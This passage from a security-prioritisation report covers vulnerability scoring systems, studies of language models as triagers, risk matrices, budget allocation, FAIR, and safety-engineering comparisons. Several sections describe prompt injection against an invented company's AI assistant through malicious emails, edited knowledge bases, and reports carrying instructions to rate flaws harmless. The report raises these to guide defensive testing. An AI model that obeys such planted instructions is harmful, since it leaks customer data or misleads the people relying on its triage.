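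The importance question can change the deadline even for a flaw that attackers have already exploited. Koscinski and colleagues applied this tree to 13 such Microsoft flaws. When they set importance to high, all 13 came out as Act. At medium, eight were Act and five were Attend. At low, eight were Attend and five were Track, so a flaw under active attack could wait for the normal schedule. The company's test machine, which nobody depends on, would probably get Attend.

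There is a good argument for not asking how important an asset is. CISA can answer the directive's other questions once for everyone, but each agency would have to judge importance separately for every asset, and many would get it wrong or never finish. Attackers also target unimportant machines, because people neglect them and they often give access to more valuable ones. But a company with five flaws and one AI assistant can manage the extra question. It should ask what would happen if the asset failed or was used against its owner, and shorten or lengthen the deadline accordingly.

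A decision tree designed for agents could include a question about what the agent has permission to do, but no finished version seems to exist. CERT/CC's tree for OWASP's AIVSS project is still a draft. A web tool called *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* is billed as combining AIVSS with SSVC, but as of December 2025 it produced a sorted list and didn't recommend an action. It sorted first by whether the organisation had confirmed that a risk factor was present in an agent, then by the flaw's CVSS severity. A low-severity flaw linked to a confirmed factor therefore ranked above a critical flaw in an agent that nobody had assessed. This is a poor way to order urgent work because the unassessed agent may well be more dangerous.

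### How far ranking systems agree

A company that changes its ranking system will probably change its list. Koscinski and colleagues compared four systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024: CVSS, EPSS, CISA's 2022 SSVC tree and the Exploitability Index. The Exploitability Index is a neural network from 2022, built by two of the study's researchers, that estimates from a flaw's description how likely attackers are to exploit it. Microsoft has its own index of the same name, and Hellsten and colleagues confuse the two.

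Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. The researchers also sorted the scores into bands and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from −0.01 to 0.03 between different systems.

The kappa figures exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers put CVSS and EPSS scores into ten equal bands, so an EPSS score of 0.15 fell in the same band as a CVSS score of 1.5. But 0.15 is a high EPSS score, which fewer than one CVE in 20 reaches, while 1.5 is a very low CVSS score. The two systems could rank every flaw in the same order and still disagree about nearly every band. Comparing the rankings directly avoids this problem and shows weak to moderate agreement between CVSS and EPSS, which is still too little for one to replace the other.

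The systems also differed in how much work they created. EPSS put only four of the 600 flaws in its top three bands. CVSS and the Exploitability Index put more than half in theirs, and so did SSVC when the researchers set importance to low or high. With importance set to medium, SSVC gave eight flaws its most urgent outcome, and all eight were in the KEV catalog. The analysts had used KEV listings as one of the facts for choosing the outcome, so this match isn't evidence that SSVC can predict attacks.

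Hellsten and colleagues found similarly high disagreement when they applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a commercial system called IronMiner to a model of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. They suggest combining the systems into a composite score. Three of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which owns IronMiner. Koscinski and colleagues warn that combining scores could amplify the noise, because the systems measure different things.

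The warning is right about averages, since averaging a CVSS score of 9 with a 1% chance of exploitation gives a meaningless number. But multiplying a probability by a cost in dollars gives an expected loss. A decision tree can also use severity and exploitation together without putting them on one scale. The systems don't need to agree, as long as each is used for what it was designed to measure.

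### Language models as triagers

Answering SSVC's questions by hand takes time, and people are not very consistent at it. Wunder and colleagues found that 68% of the CVSS users in their study changed their ratings when they reassessed the same flaw. Language models could take over some of this work, and three recent studies tested how well they do it.

In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) asked four models to answer the questions in CISA's 2022 tree for 384 CVEs. They used twelve prompt styles and three imaginary organisations (a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre), and ran every combination three times, for a total of 165,888 queries. They treated CISA's published answers as correct, except on importance, where they had to supply their own. The table shows the best F1 score on each question. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score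 is 1.

| Question | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.79 |
| Automatable | 0.66 |
| Technical impact | 0.65 |
| Mission and well-being | 0.43 |

All four results came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, but with different prompts. Each is the best result from 48 combinations of model and prompt, so a team that picked one combination in advance would probably do worse. The models did best on exploitation, where public databases contain much of the evidence, and worst on importance, which depends on facts about the organisation that a short description leaves out.

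Mistakes on single questions often led to the wrong action. Gemini reached the correct outcome slightly more than half the time. The other three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek R1) recommended too urgent an action more often than the right one. For any single flaw, too much urgency is safer than too little, but a triager that marks most of the list urgent saves little work. Gemini overstated the urgency less often than the others, but it also missed more of the urgent flaws.

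Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, gave six models the written descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs and asked for the eight base metrics of CVSS 3.1. GPT-5 did best, with 79% of its answers matching the published ones. Always choosing the most common answer would have matched 57%. Its accuracy varied widely between metrics:

| Metric | GPT-5 | Always choosing the most common answer |
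|---|---|---|
| User Interaction | 89% | 63% |
| Attack Vector | 88% | 73% |
| Attack Complexity | 85% | 84% |
| Privileges Required | 72% | 50% |
| Availability | 68% | 40% |

A team should ask for this comparison because, on Attack Complexity, GPT-5's 85% accuracy was barely better than that of a rule that always answers "low". A complete CVSS score needs all eight answers. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight right for only about 15% of flaws. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in badly described flaws.

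Asking several models didn't help much. All six gave the wrong answer on Availability for the same 29% of flaws, and the best way of combining their answers improved average accuracy by only about one percentage point. Jafarikhah and colleagues blame much of this on descriptions that leave out facts such as which privileges an attacker needs. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the published scores.

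When the researchers included the CVE number in the prompt, the triage models' accuracy rose sharply, because the models could recall the published score instead of working it out. A company that tests a model on famous CVEs could therefore greatly overestimate the model's accuracy on its own email flaw. It should test on flaws whose scores have never been published.

In *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked with Cisco on a harder task. They asked models to predict a CVSS score from a snippet of vulnerable C or C++ code of 50 to 300 characters, using 300 or 600 samples per experiment. The researchers wanted to know whether small models running on a company's own machines could do the job, since many companies won't send private code to an outside provider.

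The best result came from GPT-4o mini, a cloud model, with a mean squared error of 3.08, or a typical error of about 1.8 points. The true scores in that test had a standard deviation of 1.79, so guessing the average every time would have given a mean squared error of about 3.2. This means the model had learned almost nothing useful from the code. The best local model, CodeLlama2-13B, had a mean squared error of 4.90, which is worse than guessing the average. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues nevertheless describe a smaller version of CodeLlama2 as a practical building block for triage, which seems far too generous. Even a very good programmer would struggle to score a short snippet, because it rarely shows who can reach the code or what it protects.

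The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would almost certainly be better at reading descriptions and looking up evidence. But even a more capable model can't infer from a CVE description whether the company's test machine holds a live key. It would need the list of assets and permissions, or an answer from someone who knows. The model can reasonably gather evidence and propose answers on exploitation and automation, while staff decide on exposure and importance.

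A model that triages reports reads text from strangers, who could include instructions to rate a flaw as harmless when they report it or edit a public description of it. The model should not be able to close a report by itself, and a person should check a random sample of the flaws it ranks low, since nobody would otherwise look at them again.

### When to reopen a decision

Inside Privacy notes that the directive's deadlines change with the facts, so an agency may get more time if, for example, it takes a system off the internet. The table shows how each event alone would change the company's deadlines.

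| Event | Flaw | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog | 1. Model server | 60 days | 3 days + forensic triage |
| A firewall change exposes the server to the internet | 1. Model server | 60 days | 3 days |
| Someone publishes a tool that finds and attacks email assistants automatically | 2. Email | 14 days | 3 days |
| A new model very rarely obeys the malicious emails | 2. Email | 14 days | 60 days |
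| The company lets customers edit the knowledge base | 3. Knowledge base | Next upgrade | 60 days |
| The assistant gains the power to issue refunds | 4. Long chat | 60 days | 60 days |
| Developers store a live key on the machine | 5. Test machine | 3 days + forensic triage | 3 days + forensic triage |

The last two events greatly increase the possible damage but leave the deadline unchanged, because the directive's criteria don't include what an asset is for. Once the assistant can issue refunds, a customer who can talk it into a wrong answer can talk it into paying out money. Security teams should therefore revisit the decision whenever an AI system gains a new tool, permission, data source or form of memory, even if all four answers stay the same.

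The team should also revisit the deadline when the model changes, because an attack that failed against the old model may work on the new one, or the reverse. The team should save the malicious emails and chats that its testers wrote and rerun them after every model change. If an outside provider hosts the model and can update it without notice, the team should also rerun them on a regular schedule.

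Most of these changes start outside the security team. A product manager who adds a refund tool may have no reason to think of an old report about the long chat. Each entry on the list should therefore include the facts its deadline depends on, and the people who can change those facts should have to tell the team before they do.

The company can safely ignore other changes. Hellsten and colleagues cite a study by Tan and colleagues in which EPSS scores changed for an average of 677 flaws a day. Reopening a decision for each of them would leave no time for repairs, and the directive doesn't use EPSS anyway. A rise in score from 2% to 3% wouldn't change what the company does about its model server, but a published exploit would.

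## Choosing between fixes with limited time and money

The directive sets a deadline for each flaw, but the deadlines don't help if the company's team is too small to meet them all. A ranked list of flaws doesn't solve this, because the team has to choose between fixes, which differ in how long they take and how much danger they remove. Two fixes can also remove some of the same danger. If the list comes from a risk matrix, even the order of the flaws may be wrong.

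### How a risk matrix can reverse two risks

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. An assessor picks a row and a column for each risk, and the colour of the cell, usually green, yellow or red, shows the risk's priority. OWASP's risk rating combines likelihood and impact in much the same way.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the case against these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One of his constructions has just two levels of likelihood and two of severity. The matrix rates a risk high if both are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Cox then assumes that worse events are rarer:

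likelihood = *z* − severity

Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with the boundary at 0.5, *z* is 0.75, and a severity of 1 means a loss of $1 million. Two risks that fit the formula are:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
| B | 37.5% | $375,000 | Low | $140,625 |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B's expected loss is more than twice as large. With these settings, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so a team would do better choosing at random than following the matrix.

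Finer grids have the same weakness. A 10% chance of losing $1 million and a 50% chance of losing $200,000 have the same expected loss, and all the combinations with that expected loss form a downward-sloping curve when plotted. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so they cannot follow such curves. Cox proved that only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid meets some modest conditions, such as every red risk being larger than every green one. In that scheme, everything in the lowest likelihood row is green, however severe. The company's model server, which has no known exploit, could therefore be rated green even though an intruder would gain total control of it.

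Many published matrices break these rules. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most papers examined in one review coloured their grids inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

Rating several factors separately can also put threats in the wrong order. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) gives an example with three factors, each scored from 1 to 6. A threat scoring 3, 3 and 6 is labeled medium, medium and high, while one scoring 4, 4 and 4 is labeled medium on all three. The first looks worse, but if the factors are multiplied, the second has the higher risk, 64 compared with 54.

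How much Cox's reversal matters in practice depends on the risks. It can occur only when severe events are rarer than mild ones, which is common in security because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst attacks. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The severe infections were much rarer, yet the matrix rated the larger risks above the smaller ones. Errors appeared only when the researchers added invented data with the same pattern. The test was fairly easy to pass, because blood banks had already reduced all the high risks. The matrix also put risks that differed a thousandfold in the same low category.

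Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a risk matrix should inform decisions but not drive them. That seems right for setting aside trivial risks. But a team that has already estimated a risk's likelihood and cost to place it in the matrix may as well multiply the two and use the expected cost instead.

### Seven person-days

Suppose the company's team has seven person-days for repairs. It has already checked the test machine and found no keys that work on live systems. Each fix would reduce the company's expected yearly loss by the amount shown:

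| Fix | Days | Yearly saving | Saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the model server | 6 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Stop the assistant from sending outside mail | 4 | $140,000 | $35,000 |
| Rebuild the test machine | 3 | $15,000 | $5,000 |

If the assistant can't send outside mail, an employee has to send its replies. That employee would catch some of the false information planted in the knowledge base, which accounts for $20,000 of the $140,000.

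A team working in order of severity would start with the model server, which has a CVSS score of 9.3. Fixing it takes six of the team's seven days, which leaves too little time for either of the other fixes, so the team saves $30,000. If the team instead blocks outside mail and rebuilds the test machine, it uses all seven days and saves $155,000.

Ranking flaws by expected loss would be better than ranking them by severity, but would still ignore what the fixes cost. In simulations from Cox (2012), *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simple formulas such as probability × impact sometimes achieved only 60% of the maximum risk reduction possible with the same budget. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100% of the maximum, except with very small budgets.

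On the company's list, blocking outside mail saves by far the most per day, so it goes first. The other two fixes tie on saving per day, but only the test machine fits into the remaining three days. With ten days, the choice between them matters, because a team would save $155,000 in total by picking the test machine and $170,000 by picking the model server.

The best set of fixes changes with the time available:

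| Days available | Best set | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Test machine | $15,000 |
| 4 to 6 | Outside mail | $140,000 |
| 7 to 9 | Outside mail and test machine | $155,000 |
| 10 to 12 | Outside mail and model server | $170,000 |
| 13 | All three | $185,000 |

The test machine drops out of the best set twice as the budget grows, so no single priority list is right for every budget. Savage and colleagues, quoted in slides from Northwestern University, point out that the best set of projects may have nothing in common with the best set that is one project larger. For a short list, the team can check every combination in a spreadsheet, since three fixes have eight combinations and ten have 1,024.

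Person-days also leave out what a fix costs after the team has finished it. Alevizos (2025), in *The AI Security Zugzwang*, warns that restricting a language model's access can make it practically useless. If the company blocks outside mail, an employee who costs $40 an hour would have to check and send each of the 50,000 replies its assistant writes a year. At one minute per reply, that would cost about $33,000 a year, and blocking outside mail would still be the best fix. If each reply took four minutes, the cost would rise to about $133,000, and patching the model server would be a better use of the week.

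A narrower restriction might avoid most of this cost. The company could let the assistant send mail only to the address on the relevant customer's record, which would stop many leaks to strangers. But nobody would read the replies before they were sent, so the company would lose the $20,000 that this review would save on the knowledge-base flaw.

### Fixes that overlap

Restricting who can edit the knowledge base takes five days and saves $25,000 a year on its own. Once the company has blocked outside mail, the restriction saves only another $5,000 a year, because employees are already catching much of the false information. Together, the two fixes save $145,000 a year, which is $20,000 less than the sum of their separate savings.

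Valuing each fix separately can lead a team to the wrong choice. Suppose a team has nine days. Blocking outside mail and restricting the knowledge base appears to save $165,000, compared with $155,000 for blocking outside mail and rebuilding the test machine. But the first pair would actually save $10,000 less than the second and take two days longer. The 98 to 100% figure from Cox's simulations doesn't cover this problem, because he assumed that the fixes didn't affect one another.

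Fixes can also be linked because they succeed or fail together. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, shows that priority lists don't generally give the best result in such cases, and names ratings of information system vulnerabilities among the methods with this fault. Suppose a company can afford two of three fixes:

- Fixes A and B install the same filter on two different assistants. The filter has a 50% chance of working on both, which would save $100,000 for each assistant, and otherwise works on neither.
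- Fix C limits a third assistant's permissions. It has a 50% chance of saving $90,000, whether or not the filter works.

A team that ranks fixes by their individual expected savings and picks the top two would choose A and B. Together, these save $100,000 on average, but there is a 50% chance that they save nothing. A and C save $95,000 on average, with only a 25% chance of saving nothing. A large company might reasonably choose A and B for the extra $5,000, but a small one that couldn't survive a bad year should probably choose A and C.

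### What a test is worth

The value of information measures how much a fact matters to a decision by comparing the expected cost of the team's best choice with and without that fact.

Suppose a contractor offers to install an emergency patch on the model server for $40,000, without using any of the team's seven days. The team thinks there is a 30% chance that an intruder could reach the flaw. If so, the company's expected loss is $100,000; otherwise it is zero.

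Without more information, leaving the flaw alone costs 0.3 × $100,000, or $30,000, on average. That is less than the patch, so the team should turn the offer down. Now suppose a perfect test could show whether the flaw is reachable. The company would buy the patch only if the test found a route, so its average cost would be 0.3 × $40,000, or $12,000. The test is therefore worth

$30,000 − $12,000 = $18,000

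The value depends on the price of the patch:

| Price of patch | Best choice without the test | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Patch | $10,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| $30,000 | Either | $30,000 | $9,000 | $21,000 |
| $40,000 | Wait | $30,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| $120,000 | Wait | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

At $120,000, the patch costs more than the loss it would prevent, even if the flaw is definitely reachable. The test is therefore worth nothing, because no result would change the team's decision. The test is worth most when the patch costs $30,000, because the team then has no reason to prefer patching over not patching.

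Real tests miss some routes. If the test finds only 80% of the routes that exist and never raises a false alarm, its value falls to $14,400 when the patch costs $40,000. The test is still worth running if it costs $5,000.

The time the test takes may matter more than its price. If it takes one of the seven days, the team can still block outside mail but no longer has time to rebuild the test machine. The team then gives up the $15,000 the rebuild would save in exchange for information worth $18,000, so the test is barely worthwhile.

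Some facts that affect the decision are much easier to get. For example, the choice between blocking outside mail and patching the model server depends heavily on whether an employee needs one minute or four to check a reply. The team could find out by timing a few dozen replies in an afternoon.

### Estimating losses with ranges

All these calculations need estimates of likelihood and cost. Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, is a widely used way to produce them. FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss", then divides each part into smaller factors that are easier to estimate. For the email flaw, the team might write:

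| Factor | Meaning | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | How often someone seriously attempts the attack | 0.25 times a year | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Susceptibility | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 40% | 20% to 70% |
| Primary loss | Direct costs, such as investigating the leak | $500,000 | $200,000 to $1 million |
| Secondary loss event frequency | Chance that customers, regulators or others react in a way that costs money | 60% | 40% to 80% |
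| Secondary loss magnitude | Cost of those reactions | $2.5 million | $1 million to $5 million |

The central estimates give the same expected yearly loss as the company's earlier guess:

0.25 × 0.4 × ($500,000 + 0.6 × $2,500,000) = $200,000

Combining all the lowest values gives $12,000, and combining all the highest gives $1.75 million. Neither is likely, because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. TechTarget's *Using the FAIR model to quantify cyber-risk* describes the usual remedy, a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats many times. About nine in ten results fall between $45,000 and $500,000, and the average stays close to $200,000, if each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, high values form a long tail, and the errors are independent.

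That range describes uncertainty about the long-run average annual loss, not what the company will lose next year. The company would lose nothing to this flaw in roughly nine years out of ten and might lose $2 million in the other. A team using FAIR can also report the chance of losing more than a given amount, which is more useful to a company worried about running out of cash.

Separating primary from secondary loss helps with AI systems, where indirect losses are easy to overlook. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) gives the example of model inversion, an attack that recovers private training data from a model's answers. The attack is technically a privacy breach, but the company's losses come mainly from fines and a damaged reputation, which purely technical analyses often leave out.

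FAIR also splits susceptibility into the attacker's skill and the strength of the defences, and treats an attack as successful if the skill is greater. This describes prompt injection poorly, because an unskilled person can copy a prompt that works and a skilled one can fail through bad luck. The standard doesn't require analysts to make this split, so the company's team should estimate susceptibility directly from its own tests.

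Two FAIR Institute publications are useful for listing what might go wrong with AI, but a team still has to find its own numbers. *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, by Lebo, sorts the risks of generative AI into five groups, including employees' use of unapproved tools. *Navigating the New Frontier* covers prompt injection through agents supplied by outside companies.

FAIR estimates one scenario at a time, so overlap is still a problem. The FAIR Institute's *Best Approach to Prioritizing Risks* says that ranking risks by size assumes they are largely independent, unless the analyst accounts for the links between them. To value a set of fixes, the team should estimate the total loss without any of them and with all of them, then take the difference.

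### Whether the numbers are only guesses

One objection is that nobody knows these numbers. *Modelling cyber risk* quotes Rohan Amin, JP Morgan's chief information security officer, who called modelling a bank's loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess". A bank has far more data than the invented company, which has never had a leak through its assistant and chose its 40% success rate partly by intuition.

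Supporters of numerical estimates reply that scores contain the same guesses in a form that is harder to question. ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom* reports that the Swiss telecoms company found its coloured risk charts were biased and the meaning of "red" or "high" was unclear. NC State's *A Simpler Way to Assess Risks* (2025) argues that ratings from 1 to 5 are highly subjective. It recommends ranking risks directly, which is quicker and separates the top risks more clearly. But a ranking alone can't show whether the first risk is twice as large as the second or fifty times as large, which a team needs to know when the first takes longer to fix.

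The reply is convincing as a defence against scores, because any choice between fixes implies a judgment about their value. A team that spends its week patching the model server is acting as if the patch saves more than the $155,000 the team could have saved elsewhere, even if it has never written that number down.

This doesn't make the estimates accurate, and a dollar figure can look more reliable than it is when a manager sees it on a slide without its range. The best protection is to ask how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. For the seven-day plan, the saving from blocking outside mail would have to fall from $140,000 to below $15,000 before patching the model server became the better choice, so the team can choose correctly even if its estimate is far off. With ten days, the team would be choosing between the model server and the test machine based on savings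 of $30,000 and $15,000, which are too close for it to be confident in the choice.

Rozell advises teams with very little time to use a simple numerical model with only the most important factors, or to rely openly on expert judgement. He prefers either to a scoring system, because scoring makes subjective judgements look objective.

### Attackers who move to the next weakest point

The calculations so far treat the chance of each attack as fixed. That works for storms, but attackers can look at a company's defences and try something else. SecurityInfoWatch quotes Cox and colleagues, who warn that estimating attack probabilities directly can give mistaken results when opponents adapt. They recommend working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing a defence with those responses in mind.

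Suppose one attacker is considering the company's email flaw, its test machine and a different company. For each option, the attacker's expected gain is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost of trying:

| Attacker's option | No fixes | Outside mail blocked | Outside mail blocked and test machine rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email flaw | $15,000 | −$2,500 | −$2,500 |
| Test machine | $7,000 | $7,000 | −$500 |
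| Another company | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The attacker starts with the email flaw. If the company blocks outside mail, the test machine becomes the best target, and if it also rebuilds that machine, the attacker moves on to the other company. Rebuilding the test machine therefore does nothing against this attacker until the company has blocked outside mail. These two fixes are worth more together than separately, whereas blocking outside mail and restricting the knowledge base are worth less together than separately.

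In FAIR, analysts consider how an attacker would weigh the value, effort and risk of an attack. But if an analyst doesn't update that estimate after the team blocks outside mail, the estimated chance of an attack on the test machine won't rise.

Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*, build this kind of reaction into a full model. The team includes David Ríos Insua, and the method, adversarial risk analysis, works as follows:

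1. The defender lists the sets of defences it could buy.
2. For each set, the defender describes the attacker's options, including attacks on other organisations. Since the defender doesn't know the attacker's goals or beliefs, it gives them ranges of possible values.
3. A simulation draws values from those ranges, finds the attacker's best option, and repeats the process many times. If the attacker chooses a particular way in on 300 of 1,000 runs, the defender gives it a 30% probability.
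4. A second simulation follows successful attacks from one component to the next and adds up the losses. The defender then picks the set with the best overall result, counting the cost of the defences and its own attitude to risk.

For AI components, tests can be used to estimate the chance that a defence fails. In one experiment the paper cites, an image classifier under attack labelled about 87% of images correctly with no defence and about 93% with any of three defences. Camacho and colleagues would start from failure rates of 13% and 7%, then allow for uncertainty around them. The company could do the same with its testers' malicious emails, but the testers should write new emails for each defence, since a real attacker would.

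### Choosing defences for driverless rental cars

Camacho and colleagues apply the method to a company that rents out driverless cars, in a simplified version of a real case. Attackers can get in through the car's perception system, which detects obstacles, or its location system. From there they may reach the AI that controls speed and direction. A terrorist group and a criminal gang choose whether to target this company or one of two competitors. Other attacks, such as malicious software updates, don't depend on who the victim is.

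The company has €3,400 to spend. It can buy a firewall, a module that protects the AI from manipulated inputs, and a package of patch management and monitoring. It must also buy basic insurance or a more generous policy. That makes 16 possible sets, of which 12 meet the constraints. The three best are:

| Insurance | Defences | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | AI protection, patching and monitoring | €2,300 | €22,835 |
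| Generous | Firewall, AI protection | €2,950 | €43,919 |
| Basic | Firewall, AI protection | €1,800 | €48,186 |

The best set costs €650 less than the second best and leaves about half as much expected loss. Without the new defences, the company has a 5% chance of losing more than €1.32 million in a year. The best set lowers that threshold to €59,520.

These figures show what the defences would achieve if the model's assumptions were right. The researchers didn't compare the figures with losses from real attacks. When they varied the company's aversion to risk over a very wide range, the best set of defences stayed the same and only second and third place changed. This is reassuring, but it tests only one input, and how well each defence works is probably more important and harder to estimate.

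Camacho and colleagues concede that the method is technical and needs intensive modelling. Calculating the results for all 12 sets took about ten minutes on a laptop, so most of the effort goes into describing the system and its attackers. They argue that the stakes justify the effort, and that companies with similar systems could share templates. The effort is probably justified for a fleet of cars that could injure people, but it would be hard to justify spending more time modelling the company's five flaws than fixing them.

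The method also matters less when attackers don't choose their targets. If someone uses a script to attack every exposed machine on the internet, one company's defences won't deter them or send them to its next weakest point. Cheap AI agents make such indiscriminate attacks easier. The company should expect this kind of attack on its test machine and a more selective one on its customer records.

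A small team can get much of the benefit by choosing its fixes, then asking what a selective attacker would try next. After the company blocks outside mail and rebuilds the test machine, an obvious next target is the assistant's memory, which neither fix protects.

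## Comparison with risk ranking in safety engineering

Safety engineers have ranked possible failures in cars, weapons and nuclear reactors for decades. These failures usually don't involve an attacker who reacts to each fix. Engineers have already replaced one of their ranking methods because of a fault that AIVSS partly shares.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a product or process could fail and rate each one from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection is how likely the failure is to get past the checks, with 10 meaning that nothing would catch it. Engineers traditionally multiplied the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, which can give very different failures the same priority:

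| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes lose pressure | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
| Glovebox rattles | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | Low |

Quality Digest (2020) gives a similar pair of failures that both score 240, although one could kill a customer and the other could cause only annoyance. The older method partly allowed for this by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score. AIAG (2008), the US car industry group behind the manual, also suggested that companies not use the overall score as their main measure of risk.

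AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, replaced the product of the three ratings in a joint handbook, which AIAG (2019) announced along with new rating scales. Engineers now use the ratings to look up an action priority of high, medium or low in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority, the team must either improve its controls or record why the existing ones are good enough. This makes the new method more like SSVC than AIVSS. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) adds that teams should confirm each action worked, which for the company's email flaw would mean sending the assistant new malicious emails after the fix.

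The two methods rank the company's email and knowledge-base flaws differently. The ratings below are illustrative:

| Flaw | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Email | 9 | 5 | 4 | 180 | High |
| 3. Knowledge base | 5 | 4 | 10 | 200 | Medium |

The email flaw gets 9 for severity because the handbook uses that rating for breaches of regulations, and leaking customer records would probably break privacy law. It gets 4 for detection because the company's mail logs would show the records leaving. The knowledge-base flaw gets 10 for detection because nobody checks edits to the documents. The product ranks the knowledge-base flaw first, while the action priority ranks the email flaw first, which fits the company's loss estimates much better.

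The email flaw's detection rating is also too low. Detection in FMEA means catching a failure before it does harm, but a log reveals the leak only after the records have gone. A stricter assessor would choose 10, which would raise the product to 450 and reverse the order. The action priority depends less on this judgement, because it is high either way.

### Grading hazards in cars

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics and software, grades each hazard on three factors. Severity is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Grades run from A to D, with D the most demanding. Hazards that fall below A are labelled "quality management", which means the company's ordinary quality processes are enough.

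Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces the standard's grid of 36 combinations. The grid gives the same result as adding the three ratings, where severity runs from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 (easy to control) to 3 (hard):

| Sum of ratings | Grade | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | Quality management | 18 |
| 7 | A | 8 |
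| 8 | B | 6 |
| 9 | C | 3 |
| 10 | D | 1 |

Suppose a car's adaptive cruise control doesn't slow it enough on a tight exit ramp, and it hits the car ahead. The crash could kill someone, so severity is 3. Exit ramps are a small part of driving, so exposure is 2, and the driver can easily brake, so controllability is 1. The sum is 6, which means quality management. The hazard's final grade comes from its worst driving situation, so it might be higher than this. But the example shows how low exposure and easy control can lower the grade even when someone could die.

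*Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012) suggested grading by severity alone, partly because exposure estimates can be subjective. The assessment used a 2009 draft, but the published standard kept all three factors. Severity alone would be a bad rule for the company's repair list, because it would put the model server back in first place. It makes more sense for deciding how carefully to design and test a function, which is the decision ISO 26262 grades are meant to guide, because a company can give every dangerous function a thorough design review but has to repair some severe flaws before others.

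Engineers can also grade hazards before a design exists. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues found four potential hazards for a generic electric power steering system and six for a generic steer-by-wire system, which sends the driver's commands electronically. They did not estimate how likely parts were to fail, because there was no specific design to assess. An AI team could do the same for a planned agent by asking what harm the agent could do with each proposed tool.

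Controllability is worth copying too. If the company's assistant emails a customer's records to a stranger, nobody can stop it. Having an employee approve each email would help, but perhaps less than it seems. Becker and colleagues cite studies showing that people struggle to stay engaged when they are only monitoring a system. An employee who has approved 500 harmless emails may not read the next one carefully.

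### Ranking nuclear components

Nuclear engineers build a model of the combinations of failures that could damage a reactor's core and estimate how often each would happen. They can then rank a component by how much the total risk would change if it never failed or had definitely failed. Vesely and Davis (1985), in *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, developed measures of this kind to help set priorities for inspections and improvements. According to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, the two that analysts typically use are Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth:

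Fussell-Vesely importance = (current risk − risk if the component never fails) ÷ current risk

risk achievement worth = risk if the component has failed ÷ current risk

NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, treats a component as potentially safety-significant if it exceeds any of three thresholds. One of its examples is a valve, A, that has two similar valves alongside it:

| Measure | Valve A | Threshold |
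|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely importance, all failures | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Risk achievement worth, valve A's own failures | 1.7 | 2 |
| Risk achievement worth, all three valves failing from a shared cause | 54 | 20 |

Losing valve A alone would multiply the risk by 1.7, but losing all three valves would multiply it by 54. A company whose assistants share one model has the same problem, because a flaw in that model could affect all of them at once.

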